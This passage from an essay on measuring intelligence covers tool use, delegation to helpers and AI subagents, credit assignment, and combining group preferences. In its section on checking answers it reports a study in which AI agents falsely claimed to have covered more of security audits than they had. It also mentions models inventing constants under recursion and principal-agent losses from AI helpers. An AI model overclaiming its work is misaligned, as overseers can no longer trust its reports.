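It often makes sense to give less credit for assisted work. Examiners, for example, expect more from students who may bring their notes. The index works similarly, since we can read Q + hP as the ability we should expect from this agent once it has the tool. The index then rises only if the agent gets more out of the tool than we expected, which is a reasonable way to measure skill with tools.

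The index is also less harsh on strong agents than the table suggests, because both agents in the table have the same Q. Q is meant to track expertise, so an agent that performs better would normally have a higher Q. Suppose Q is always ten times an agent's performance when it works alone. The agent at 0.6 then has a Q of 6 and, with hP still at 2, has to improve by a factor of more than 4/3, to above 0.8. The agent at 0.2 still has a Q of 2 and has to get above 0.4, so both need a gain of more than 0.2. Whenever Q is proportional to this performance, every agent has to gain the same amount for its index to rise.

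Even so, the correction can't work properly near the top of the scale. An agent at 0.9 can't gain more than 0.1, so under the same assumptions its index must fall, however skilfully it uses the tool. One way to avoid this would be to compare odds, as the logarithmic weights for Halmes's voters did. If the tool doubles a typical user's odds of success, we would expect someone at 0.6 to reach 0.75 and someone at 0.9 to reach about 0.95, which leaves both room to do better than expected.

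The larger problem is that the index can fall when someone achieves more goals, even though The Theory of Intelligences begins with intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. A surgeon whose success rate rises from 60% to 95% with a scanner may get a lower index, and an agent that tried to maximise the index would then refuse the scanner. The index is defensible as a measure of credit for an achievement, but it is wrong as a measure of the ability to achieve goals when a tool helps a competent person, so an examiner would need to report plain performance beside it.

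The index can also rise when a person loses skills. If performance with the tool stays at 0.9 and hP stays at 2, but a lack of practice reduces Q from 2 to 1, the index rises from 0.675 to 1.8. Yet the person does no better with the tool and presumably does worse without it.

### The revised equations

The version of *A Theory of Intelligences* posted on Preprints.org in May 2024 only replaced the letter h in the proxy equation with i. *Towards a Theory of Intelligences* (Hochberg, 2025) changed several of the equations. Like the earlier versions, it is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

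| | April 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance I | U(α + βA) | Useful information gained, divided by the useful information on the best path |
| Index without a tool | CI/Q² | CI/Q |
| Index with a tool | C·I{P}/((hP + Q)Q) | C·I{P}/(iP + Q) |
| The index rises if I{P}/I exceeds | 1 + hP/Q | 1 + iP/Q |
| Definition of a proxy | Any support that was not part of the system at its start | Any support, including outside systems |

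A tool raises the index under the same condition in both years' formulas, because the extra Q in the 2024 versions cancels out. The points above about strong and weak agents therefore still apply.

Dropping the second division by Q is an improvement. If C and Q are both in bits, the 2024 index is in units of 1/bits, and measuring them in bytes instead would make it eight times as large. The 2025 index has no units, so it is the same in bits or bytes.

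The new definition of performance removes the constants α and β, so it no longer requires an arbitrary choice between solvers and planners. The mechanic now scores 0.5 because she gained 3 of a possible 6 bits. An intermediate formula in the paper multiplies two separate sums, which would give her a perfect score of 1. However, the final formula does follow if one applies the planning term to each subgoal separately, as Hochberg's explanation suggests.

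The 2025 revision also fixes the planning score, which used to compare averages. Suppose the best path had consisted of one test worth 4 bits and another worth 2, and the mechanic had run only the first. She would have averaged 4 bits a test against 3 on the best path, so her planning score would have been 4/3, as if she had done better than the best path. The revision compares totals, so she scores 4 bits out of 6, or 2/3.

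Under the old definition of a proxy, a calculator counts as one if somebody adds it to a machine a day after the machine is built, but not if it was there from the start. Two machines that behave identically from then on could therefore have different indices because of their history. The new definition removes this oddity, but it doesn't explain where a system stops and its support begins, so Otto's notebook could still count as part of either.

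### What the proxy equation leaves out

In 2024, Hochberg called I{P} an "undefined function". The 2025 version drops that phrase but still gives no formula. Without one, the theory can't predict whether a tool will help, so an examiner has to measure performance with the tool and put the result into the equation.

Hochberg says that the equation also doesn't show how an agent uses a proxy in solving and planning. A better display on the mechanic's testing device might let her read both results fully, which would raise her solving score to 1 and, by the 2024 formula, her performance from 0.625 to about 0.83. A checklist that told her which tests to run might instead raise her planning score to 1 and her performance to 0.75. With both, her performance would be 1. All three cases go into the equation as a single value of I{P}, so it doesn't show that the display and the checklist help in different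 ways.

It is also unclear who gained the information. If a device identifies the faulty part at the press of a button, the mechanic has her 6 bits after one step. We could credit them to her, or say that the device gained them and she only read the screen. The theory has a separate term for tools, but we still have to decide where the agent ends and the tool begins when we count the bits.

Even with these gaps filled, the quantities would be hard to measure. Hochberg says that the indices won't be practical to estimate, particularly for living things, and offers them as a conceptual starting point. Q is especially hard to estimate because experience changes it. He suggests that an examiner could judge Q or base it on the average ability of a population.

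The 2025 paper contains another indicator that may suit tools better, though Hochberg doesn't use it for them. It compares a system's probability of reaching a result, P₁, with that of some reference, P₀:

$$\log_2 P_1-\log_2 P_0$$

He suggests random noise, a benchmark or the agent's own past ability as the reference. One could also use the agent without its tool. Raising the probability of success from 0.6 to 1.0 would then count as a gain of about 0.74 bits, and raising it from 0.2 to 0.9 as about 2.17 bits. The tool's contribution would be positive whenever it made success more likely, and nobody would have to estimate h or Q. This number describes what the tool adds for a particular user, so it would be reported alongside the user's own score.

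### Predictions about proxies

The 2024 paper says that the theory makes testable predictions. In 2025, Hochberg wrote that rigorous predictions were not yet possible, but he kept most of the earlier ones as speculation.

One idea is that simple tools help mainly with single steps, and by making those steps easier, they make planning practical. Proxies that can plan for themselves can make much more complex goals achievable. Hochberg cites a 2017 study by the neuroscientist John Duncan and colleagues, in which people of different abilities did about equally well once an examiner had divided complex problems into parts for them. This fits the idea that weaker solvers most need help with planning. But the examiner already understood the problems, and a helper like that has drawbacks that a checklist doesn't.

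Hochberg also expects tools and their users to evolve together. If a tool is reliable enough, its users may come to depend on it and lose resource-intensive abilities that it has made redundant. Researchers could look for this by periodically testing people without their tools. They would have to measure plain performance, because the index with the tool can rise as the user's own ability declines.

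The most specific prediction is that the distribution of intelligence with a new proxy, such as the internet, will shift from a positive skew to a negative one as people adopt it. At first, a few people should do much better than everyone else, and once most people have adopted the proxy, a few should do much worse. For example, if people score 0.3 without the tool and 0.9 with it, the distribution has a long upper tail when one person in ten has it and a long lower tail when nine in ten do.

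This prediction is probably true of performance, but the spread of any useful tool would have the same effect, so it gives little support to this theory in particular. It may not be true of the theory's own index. If people score 0.6 without the tool and 0.9 with it, and Q and hP are both 2 as before, the index falls by a quarter for those who adopt it. The early adopters would then form a lower tail, and the skew would go from negative to positive as the tool spread. Anyone testing the prediction would first have to decide whether "proxy-supported intelligence" means performance or the index.

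### Other people as proxies

Hochberg also counts other people as proxies, and calls collective intelligence "a form of proxy". The 2025 version describes it both as something that evolves for the collective and as a proxy for each member. Treating a group as a proxy is natural when asking what membership does for one person, which Bingley and colleagues also wanted to measure. This approach gives each member a separate index but doesn't produce one for the group.

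The members of Vera's consultation team score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 alone and 0.65 together. Each member has the other two as proxies. In this example, all three have the same Q and get the same help, and performance has to improve by a factor of more than 1.25 for the index to rise. The first two members improve by factors of about 1.63 and 1.3, so their indices go up. The best player improves by a factor of only 1.08, so that player's index goes down. By this measure, the team has made two members more intelligent and one less, even though all three played the same moves and got the same result.

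## Outsourcing: handing part of a problem to another solver

Suppose Vera uses a chess program and also hires an analyst to evaluate positions. Hochberg counts both as proxies, but only her use of the analyst is outsourcing. The program evaluates any position she enters, as often as she likes. The analyst has to work out each position, can't help two players at once, and may be slow on purpose because he charges by the hour.

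The boundary between outsourcing and tool use isn't sharp. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes software for personal AI assistants, distinguishes tools from subagents, which are helpers that an AI agent starts to handle part of a task. Tools extend what the agent can do in the world, while subagents extend what it can think. By that test, Vera's chess program is a helper too. The form of the request may be a better test. A program needs exact input, while a helper has to interpret a description in ordinary language, so even a good helper can solve the wrong problem if the description is vague.

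An agent that outsources well has to know what it can't do itself, whom to ask, and whether the answer is good. These skills can raise an agent's universal intelligence score in environments that contain helpers. The formula doesn't show when asking is worthwhile, but a model from economics does.

### Workers and experts

Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, showed that a hierarchy is a natural arrangement for organizations in which it is costly to match each problem with someone who can solve it. Production workers learn to solve the common or easy problems, and specialists deal with the exceptions.

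Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, use a version simple enough to work out by hand. Each problem has a difficulty between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A person with knowledge z solves every problem easier than z, so z is also the share of problems that person can solve alone. Everyone has time for one problem. A worker who gets stuck can ask an expert, and each question takes up a fraction h of the expert's time, even if the expert doesn't know the answer either. A group of n workers gets stuck n(1 − z) times on average, so the expert's time is full when

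$$h\,n\,(1-z)=1$$

If the expert has knowledge s, the team solves ns problems.

Suppose the workers can solve problems up to 0.6 and the expert up to 0.9, and each question takes 0.2 of the expert's time. The expert can then serve 12.5 workers. They solve 7.5 problems themselves and bring the other 5 to the expert, who solves 3.75 of them. The team solves 11.25 problems, compared with 8.4 if everyone, including the expert, works alone.

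| Expert's time per question | Workers per expert | Team solves | Same people working alone solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12.5 | 11.25 | 8.4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 2.4 |

In the last row, answering a question takes as long as tackling a problem from scratch, and the team does worse than its members would separately. (Ide and Talamàs allow only costs below 1, so this is the limiting case.) Comparing ns with nz + s shows that the hierarchy pays when

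$$h<\frac{s-z}{s(1-z)}$$

which is about 0.83 for these people.

Whether the team has an advantage depends on the baseline here too. In the first row, the team solves 0.83 problems per person, which is less than the expert's 0.9, and its total is below the 12.15 that 13.5 people with the expert's knowledge would solve without any hierarchy. The team does well because it has only one expert and doesn't use that person's time on problems that others can solve.

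Garicano and Hubbard, in *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, estimated from data on US lawyers that working in hierarchies raises the profession's output by at least 30%. The estimate depends on a model of this kind being roughly right. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2005), in *Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy*, point out that the same pattern of who helps whom can describe a market for consulting or referrals as well as a firm. The market version is closer to what Vera does when she pays an analyst.

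The assumption that knowledge is a single number is very restrictive. It implies that the expert can solve everything the workers can, so the team never solves a problem that the expert couldn't solve alone. *The Turing Valley* (2024) models people and AI systems as having several kinds of knowledge, so that together they can solve problems neither could solve alone. For example, suppose each problem has a legal part and a medical part of independent difficulty. One person can handle 90% of the legal parts and 50% of the medical ones, and another person can do the reverse. Each solves 45% of problems alone, but if each takes the part they know best, they solve 81%.

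### AI systems as workers and experts

Ide and Talamàs add AI agents to the hierarchy. The agents all have the same knowledge, and firms can run as many as they can rent computers for. Computing power is so plentiful in the model that some agents always work alone. Competition therefore sets the rent for the computing power to run one agent equal to what an agent produces alone.

If an AI agent with the same knowledge replaces the human expert in the first row of the table, the 12.5 workers still solve 11.25 problems. They pay 0.9 for the AI agent and keep 10.35, or about 0.83 each instead of 0.6. If AI agents replace the workers instead, the human expert pays 7.5 in rent and keeps 3.75, compared with 0.9 from working alone. In both cases the people get the whole gain, because only their time is scarce.

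Some people, however, end up worse off. If the AI agents are about as able as ordinary workers, the best human experts move to helping the AI agents. The people who remain workers have to rely on less able experts, so each solves fewer problems. Tests before and after would show a decline in these workers' assisted performance, even though they know as much as before. A person's performance with help therefore depends on who else is competing for the helpers.

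The results also depend on whether the AI can only give advice. Advice-only AI mainly benefits the least knowledgeable people, because it doesn't compete with them for work and its lack of other uses keeps it cheap. Total output is higher when the AI can also work on its own, but the most knowledgeable people then get most of the benefit.

### Knowing when to ask, and whom

Workers in these models always notice when they are stuck, and everyone can see what everyone else knows. If workers instead notice only half of their failures, they ask half as many questions. The expert can then serve 25 workers, but the number of problems solved per person falls from 0.83 to 0.72, or 18.75 for the whole team. The team also hands in five wrong answers that the workers believe are right.

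Asking too often is also wasteful. *DecisionBench* (2026), a test of how AI agents delegate, instructs agents to use another model if it has a materially higher success rate on the skill required, and not to delegate when the gain in quality is worth less than the cost. If Vera finds the right move half the time, her analyst finds it nine times in ten, and the right move is worth £10 to her, she should pay him up to £4.

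AI agents don't clearly follow this rule. On the accounting tasks in *APEX-Accounting* (2026), Claude Fable 5 started subagents in 89% of its attempts, but its score changed by less than a point under the software setup used to count them. Grok 4.5 delegated in 69% of attempts and was the only model to improve significantly. The paper attributes heavy delegation to the models' preferences rather than to any gain in performance.

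The choice of helper can also go wrong. The marking scheme in *SwarmBench* (2026) lists common failures, such as picking a helper without regard to the subtask, giving several helpers overlapping jobs, or assigning a role as vague as "help me think". In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) note that a delegator much more capable than the helper may overestimate what the helper knows, and the helper may be reluctant to object. This problem is familiar from aviation and medicine.

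If the expert is in charge from the start, workers who miss their own mistakes don't have to judge when they need help. In Garicano's hierarchy, workers pass hard problems up to experts, whereas in *Delegent* (2026) a strong, expensive language model plans each task, passes easy subtasks down to a cheaper model and writes the final answer. The strong model rereads its whole context at every step, so the cheapest plan is the one in which it takes the fewest steps. Both arrangements save the expert's time, but an expert in charge has to do some work on every task, including those the weaker member could have handled alone.

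Outsourcing may not help if the helper's interests differ from those of the person delegating, who can't observe everything the helper does. Economists call this the principal–agent problem. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) applies the idea to AI systems and proposes measuring the resulting loss against what the helper was authorised to do, as well as whether the task succeeded. Vera's analyst might find the best move but charge her for three hours when he worked only one. Monitoring him would reduce the loss but, according to the theory, probably wouldn't eliminate it.

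### Who gets the credit

Suppose a worker and an expert work on a problem together. Alone, the worker succeeds with probability 0.6 and the expert with probability 0.9. Together they also succeed with probability 0.9, because the expert can solve everything the worker can. There are several reasonable ways to divide the credit.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed one in 1953. Imagine the members joining one at a time, record how much each adds on arrival, and average over all possible orders:

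| Order of joining | Worker adds | Expert adds |
|---|---|---|
| Worker first | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Expert first | 0 | 0.9 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The shares always add up to what the whole group achieves, here 0.9.

The other method compares the group's result G with what it would have been without the member:

$$D_i=G-G_{\text{without }i}$$

The worker gets 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, and the expert gets 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, called this kind of quantity the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film about a man who sees the world as if he had never existed. Later researchers call it the difference reward.

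The methods credit the worker differently because the Shapley value includes what the worker could do before the expert joins, while the difference reward is based only on the full group, where the worker is redundant. The worker is redundant only because this expert has nothing else to do. In the team with 12.5 workers, removing one worker loses 0.9 solved problems but frees enough of the expert's time to solve 0.07 others, so each worker's difference reward is about 0.83. The expert's is 3.75, the number of solved problems the team would lose if the workers had to manage alone. These rewards add up to 14.1, although the team solves only 11.25 problems. For the pair, they added up to 0.3, a third of what the pair achieved.

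Difference rewards are therefore a poor way to share out a prize, but Wolpert and his colleagues wanted them for coordinating large groups without central control. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) ask what each member should try to maximise so that the group as a whole does well. The difference reward subtracts what the group would have achieved without the member from what it did achieve. The member can't change the amount subtracted, so anything that raises its own reward raises the group's result by the same amount.

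Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer tested this with 168 simulated agents, each of which chose one night a week to go to a bar. With y people there, a night was worth

$$y\,e^{-y/6}$$

to the group, which is highest when six people come. The agents learned from one of three rewards. The results come from a typical run after 2,000 weeks:

| Each agent's reward | Average weekly result for the group |
|---|---|
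| Difference reward | 13.05 |
| The group's whole result | 6.01 |
| An equal share of that night's value | 3.25 |

With the difference reward, six agents went on each of six nights, and the other 132 all went on the seventh. This is the best arrangement for the group because there are far too many agents, and crowding one night keeps the other six uncrowded. Agents rewarded with the whole group's result eventually did just as well, but they took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long, because each agent's effect was hard to distinguish from the effects of the other 167. Agents rewarded with a share of their night's value spread out evenly, which made every night too crowded.

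In the best arrangement, an agent on one of the six good nights has a difference reward of only about 0.03, because the group would do nearly as well with five people that night. All 168 rewards add up to about 1.2, while the group earns about 13. The rewards guide the agents almost perfectly, but they are a poor measure of how much of the result the agents produced.

Researchers who train teams of language models now face the same choice. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) uses Shapley values and claims that they rule out free-riding. But Shapley values give our worker 0.3, although the expert would have done just as well alone. Computing them exactly also requires a score for every subgroup, and a team of twenty has more than a million subgroups. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) therefore starts from the Shapley formula but in practice gives each worker agent the team's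 reward minus the reward with that agent's part masked out. This is the difference reward, which would give our worker 0 and our expert 0.3, rather than their Shapley values of 0.3 and 0.6.

Neither method credits the worker for deciding to ask. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) could fill this gap because it divides credit among actions instead of agents. If a worker is stuck on a problem that the expert can solve, solving it requires both the worker's question and the expert's answer, so Shapley's rule would give each half the credit. This seems the right approach for outsourcing, where much of the skill is knowing when to ask.

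### Consulting copies without end

So far the helper has known something the person asking didn't. Now suppose a solver with limited time can hand any subquestion to a copy of itself, which can consult further copies, and so on without end. If each copy asks five subquestions, the tenth level of consultation has nearly ten million copies. Extra copies added nothing in Hong and Page's model, but here they could help because each brings its own time and memory.

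Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned this idea into a method for training AI systems on tasks too hard for a person to judge. They called it Iterated Amplification:

1. A person receives a question and breaks it into subquestions.
2. Copies of the AI system answer the subquestions. At first their answers are random.
3. The person combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
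4. The system learns to give that combined answer directly.
5. The process repeats with the improved system as the helper.

If all goes well, the system eventually approximates what Christiano and colleagues call an "exponentially large team" of copies of the person. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) covers several later variants, including one where the person also uses the helpers to inspect the system during training.

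The 2018 experiments used five toy tasks. In one, the system is given a shuffle of up to 64 items and must work out where an item lands after the shuffle is repeated many times. To find the result of eight shuffles, it finds where the item lands after four, then where an item in that position lands after four more. The system learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, whereas training on the correct answers took tens of millions of examples. But a hand-written program supplied these demonstrations, so the experiments don't show whether people can split up real problems.

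Recent systems consult copies of themselves while they work, not only during training. In the method that *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes, the model writes a subquestion between two special markers. A new copy starts with only that subquestion in its context and returns only its answer to the copy that wrote the subquestion. Christiano and colleagues' idealisation is thus no longer just a training scheme, and researchers can examine its premises one by one.

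### Whether problems divide

In theory, consultation can add a great deal of power. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) considers models whose context, the text they can take in at once, grows polynomially with the size of the problem. A single run of such a model can solve only problems in P, those a computer can solve in polynomial time. If the model can call copies of itself to any depth, it can solve every problem that a computer can solve in exponential time. But if the number of levels is fixed, however large, it can do no more than a single model that keeps summarising its own notes. Roughly, this is because each copy waiting for an answer stores part of the work, and a fixed number of them can't store much.

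These theorems show that a suitable way of dividing the work exists, but they don't show that a trained model will find it. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) found that accuracy fell at a depth of only two, and one model, DeepSeek v3.2, took more than twelve minutes on a single question. On a task that only required finding a fact in a long text, the subquestions led a model to make up mathematical and physical constants instead of searching. Those models are no longer the strongest, so newer ones may do better.

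Christiano and colleagues accept that dividing an interesting problem can be much less efficient than treating it as a whole, but they argue that the division only has to give some improvement over a single copy. If ten copies do 10% better than one, the system can learn from that improvement, and the copies can work one after another when a task has to be done in order. This is a fair defence of the training method, where the extra work happens once. It is less useful to someone who has to run all ten copies every time, and the losses from dividing a task can be large. On Kim and colleagues' planning tasks, teams did much worse than a single agent.

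### Whether errors accumulate

If a solution needs all of its hundred steps to be right and each is right 99% of the time, the solution is right only 37% of the time. The 2018 experiments showed a mild form of this, as accuracy fell slightly with each increase in depth.

Voting on every step can prevent it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) gave language models a puzzle with 20 disks that takes over a million moves. Each call to a model decided a single move, and the system kept sampling until one candidate was a fixed number of votes ahead. It finished without a mistake. To see why voting is so effective, suppose there are only two candidates, each vote is right with probability p, and the winner must lead by k votes. The chance of a wrong decision is

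$$\frac{(1-p)^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}$$

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, the chance that a step fails is about one in a million, so a million-step task succeeds about a third of the time. Raising p to 0.999 increases the task's success rate to 99.9%.

Like Condorcet's theorem, the formula assumes that errors are independent across votes, but copies of one solver are especially likely to make the same mistakes. The puzzle was also unusually easy to divide, because its solution was already a sequence of small moves. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) develops a general theory of when splitting up a task and cross-checking the pieces drives errors towards zero. The theory covers failures that show up as missing answers, but not debates between agents, where a message can sound confident and persuasive but be wrong.

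### Whether answers can be checked

An agent can safely hand over work, even to a helper it doesn't trust, if it can easily check the answer. Tomašev and colleagues give mathematical proofs and formally verified code as examples, and open-ended research as work that is hard to check. They propose "contract-first decomposition", in which an agent delegates a piece of work only if there is a precise way to verify the result, and otherwise divides it further until there is. This assumes that work can be divided into parts that can be checked. In Christiano and colleagues' example of comparing two designs for a city's transport system, helpers could estimate the costs and find the routes that serve people badly. But somebody still has to decide how much a bad route matters, and dividing that question further won't make it a factual one.

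*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Database entries, test results and receipts are evidence that doesn't depend on the helper's account of what it did. But a goal such as making a document accurate needs several kinds of check, including human judgement.

In practice, the account is often most of what the delegator gets. The strong model in *Delegent* receives only the subagent's final report, and its instructions limit it to a few targeted checks of its own. Such reports can be unreliable. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave AI agents large reviews to do, such as a security audit of a billing service. In 87 of 128 incomplete reviews by two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Fable, the agent explicitly claimed to have covered more than it had. The rate was 56% when the agent had used subagents and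 74% when it hadn't, but the agents chose when to delegate, so this doesn't show that delegating made them more honest.

Even a careful delegator may decide that checking isn't worth the trouble. Suppose an employee gets 80% of her answers right and an AI helper gets 70% right. If she checks the helper's work and redoes the answers she finds wrong, again getting 80% right, she beats her own accuracy only if she catches more than about 42% of its mistakes. Delegating without checking saves her an hour per answer but adds one mistake in every ten answers. If each mistake loses her employer 50 hours but loses her only five, she gains half an hour per answer on balance and her employer loses four hours. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) concludes from a more general model that delegation improves quality only when the checking is reliable enough, and that workers who act sensibly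 for themselves can still make their institution's work worse.

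## Whether a group has one goal

An employee who delegates work without checking it can save herself time but lose her employer more. To judge how well the two did together, we have to decide whose gains and losses count. Theories of a single agent avoid this question by assuming one reward or one goal. Universal intelligence adds up a single stream of rewards, and Hochberg's index measures progress towards one goal at a time.

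Some groups get a common reward from outside. Vera's consultation team wins or loses one game, and all three players share the result. An examiner can score the team's joint policy on that result even if the players disagree about every move.

In other groups, the members want different things. A family choosing where to live has no common goal until somebody decides how much each person's wishes count. An examiner can always get a well-defined score by imposing a reward, such as the family's total income, but that score measures how well the family earns money, which may not be what any of them is trying to do.

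### Adding up what the members want

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave conditions under which a group's goal has to be a weighted sum of its members' goals. Utility here is a number for how much someone wants an outcome, and the expected utility of an uncertain prospect is its average utility, weighted by probability. The conditions are:

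- Every member ranks prospects by expected utility.
- The group does too.
- Everyone agrees on the probabilities.
- If every member is indifferent between two prospects, so is the group. This is a form of the Pareto condition, which makes a group follow its members when they are unanimous.

The group's utility U for an outcome x must then be

$$U(x)=\sum_i w_i\,u_i(x)+c$$

where uᵢ is member i's utility, wᵢ is that member's weight and c is a constant.

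The proof starts with a list of the members' expected utilities for each prospect. If two prospects have the same list, every member is indifferent between them, so the group must be too. The group's expected utility therefore depends only on the list. For each member and for the group, the expected utility of a coin toss between two prospects is the average of the prospects' expected utilities. The only functions of the list that preserve these averages are weighted sums plus a constant.

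This form of the Pareto condition allows zero or negative weights, but stronger forms exclude them (Dietrich, 2021, *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*). If the group must rank one option at least as high as another whenever every member does, no weight can be negative. If the group's preference must also be strict whenever at least one member's is, every weight must be positive.

Suppose Lena and Raj are planning a holiday. Lena's utilities are 1 for the seaside, 0 for the mountains and 0.6 for a city, and Raj's are 0, 1 and 0.6. With a weight of one half each, the pair's utilities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, so they go to the city. Both prefer this to tossing a coin between the seaside and the mountains.

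If a group's members share the same beliefs, single-agent theories can cover the group even when the members want different things. The examiner gives the group a weighted sum of the members' rewards, so the group's expected total is the same weighted sum of the members' expected totals.

But somebody has to choose the weights. Suppose one joint policy earns Lena 0.9 and Raj 0.2, and another earns them 0.5 each. With equal weights, the first policy scores 0.55 and the second 0.5. If Lena's weight is 0.4 and Raj's is 0.6, the first scores 0.48 and the second, still at 0.5, is better.

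The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and they have no meaning apart from the scale of the utilities. Mononen traces this criticism to Amartya Sen, John Broome and John Weymark in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. If we multiply all of Raj's utilities by ten and divide his weight by ten, the group makes the same choices. So "equal weights" means nothing until someone decides how a unit of Raj's utility compares with a unit of Lena's.

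The theorem also conflicts with some ideas of fairness. If Lena and Raj have equal weights and equally want a prize they can't divide, the group must be indifferent between giving it to Lena and tossing a coin for it. Anyone who thinks the coin toss is better has to reject one of the conditions, most likely the one that the group ranks prospects by expected utility.

### When the members also disagree about the facts

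Harsanyi's result generally fails when the members have different beliefs as well as different utilities. Suppose the outcome of a plan depends on the weather, and let pᵢ(s) be the probability that member i gives to the weather s. If the group follows unanimous preferences, Harsanyi's argument again makes its value for a plan a weighted sum of the members' values. Apart from constants, the part of this sum that belongs to the weather s is

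$$P(s)\,U(x)=\sum_i w_i\,p_i(s)\,u_i(x)$$

where P is the group's own probability. Member i's weight in the weather s is therefore wᵢpᵢ(s). If Lena gives rain a probability of 0.9, Raj gives it 0.1 and they start with equal weights, Lena counts nine times as much as Raj for what happens in the rain and a ninth as much for what happens in dry weather. A single utility U would need the same ratio in both. With two members, that is possible only if they have the same beliefs, if their utilities are the same apart from scale, or if one of them has no weight at all.

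In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, Mongin (1995) proved general results of this kind. If the group has to follow its members only when they all strictly prefer the same option, one member must be a dictator whose preferences the group adopts. Under the strong Pareto condition, the group must also prefer an option when some members prefer it and the rest are indifferent. A group that adopts a dictator's preferences would break that rule when the dictator is among the indifferent members, so no solution is left. The results rest on technical restrictions, mainly that no member's beliefs or utilities are a combination of the others'. Mongin later stressed that relaxing these restrictions allows unexpected solutions.

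One way out is to drop the demand that the group always follow unanimous preferences. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler argue that this demand isn't very plausible when beliefs differ, and give the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. In Dietrich's version, both value winning at 1 and not fighting at 0, but the first values losing at −5 and the second values it at 0. Each believes he has an 85% chance of winning, so the first expects 0.1 from the duel and the second expects 0.85. Both prefer to fight, but they can't both be right about who would win.

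If the pair averages its members' beliefs and utilities, it gives each man an even chance of winning, and it values a win for the first at 0.5 and a win for the second at −2. The duel is then worth −0.75, so the pair refuses it even though both members want to fight, which seems wiser. Mongin called agreement like theirs "spurious" because it rests on contradictory beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues therefore require the group to follow unanimous preferences only when the members agree on the probabilities relevant to the options. Under that weaker condition, the group can use a weighted average of its members' utilities and a separate weighted average of their probabilities.

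Dietrich found that when new information arrives, the result of averaging probabilities in this way depends on whether the group averages before or after updating. Part of the second man's confidence comes from thinking that he may have a superior weapon. If both men learn that he has no such weapon and each updates by Bayes' rule, the average of their new beliefs gives the first man a 72% chance of winning. If the pair instead updates its earlier average by Bayes' rule, it gets 83%. The pair should fight if this chance is above 80%, so the two methods lead to opposite decisions, and a group that re-averages its members' beliefs after every discovery can't reliably keep to a plan.

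Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities, and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1, solves this problem. The first man's chance is then about 80.5%, whether the pair pools first or updates first. Dietrich proved that a group can both maximise expected utility and update by Bayes' rule only if it combines utilities by a weighted sum and beliefs by a weighted geometric mean. The proof assumes that the group's preferences vary continuously with its members' and that it respects unanimous indifference when the members share all their beliefs. (The result also fails, oddly, when there are exactly two possible states of the world.)

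Such a group is one agent with a fixed utility and a fixed prior, but it sometimes overrules all its members. For example, before the news about the weapon, it refuses the duel that both men want.

### A shared agent that settles bets

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, keep the Pareto condition but drop the fixed weights. They consider principals who will share an agent, such as a robot, and must agree on its policy in advance. The principals want a Pareto-optimal policy, so no other policy would be better for one of them without being worse for another. Each principal judges the policies by their own beliefs.

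Critch and Russell prove that such an agent must evaluate each principal's expected utility using that principal's own beliefs. It must also multiply each principal's weight by the probability that this principal had given to what the agent has since observed. Suppose Lena and Raj share a robot, and it rains:

| | Lena | Raj |
|---|---|---|
| Weight at the start | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability given to rain | 0.9 | 0.1 |
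| Weight times probability | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Weight after rain, rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If it rains again after the same two forecasts, Lena's weight rises to about 0.988. If the second day is dry, the weights return to one half each.

This can reverse the robot's choices even when neither principal cares about the weather. Suppose one plan is worth 1 to Lena and nothing to Raj, and another is worth 5 to Raj and nothing to Lena. At the start, the robot values the plans at 0.5 and 2.5, so it prefers Raj's. After one rainy day, it values them at 0.9 and 0.5, so it prefers Lena's.

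In Critch and Russell's example, a robot acts for Alice, who is 90% sure that a cake will be red, and Bob, who is 90% sure that it will be green. For each of them, half the cake is worth 20 and the whole cake 30. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27. This second policy is in effect a bet between them on the colour, and no fixed weighting of their utilities leads to it, even if the robot may use the colour to break ties.

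An ordinary agent with a fixed utility and prior changes its choices in response to an observation only if the observation changes what it expects its actions to achieve. Once the cake is on the table, the robot knows the result of each way of dividing it, and neither Alice nor Bob cares about the colour. An agent that maximised a fixed weighted sum of their utilities would therefore have no reason to treat a red cake differently from a green one. Because the robot does treat them differently, its goal itself seems to have changed.

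A result by Critch and Russell offers a formal way around this. A Pareto-optimal policy is also the best policy for a single problem in which a hidden coin flip at the start determines whose beliefs are true and whose utility counts. When the robot sees a red cake, it becomes more confident that the coin landed on Alice's side. This gives the robot a fixed prior and a fixed utility, but only by making the utility depend on an imaginary coin. The construction also fits badly with universal intelligence, where the agent sees its rewards, because a reward could reveal how the coin landed.

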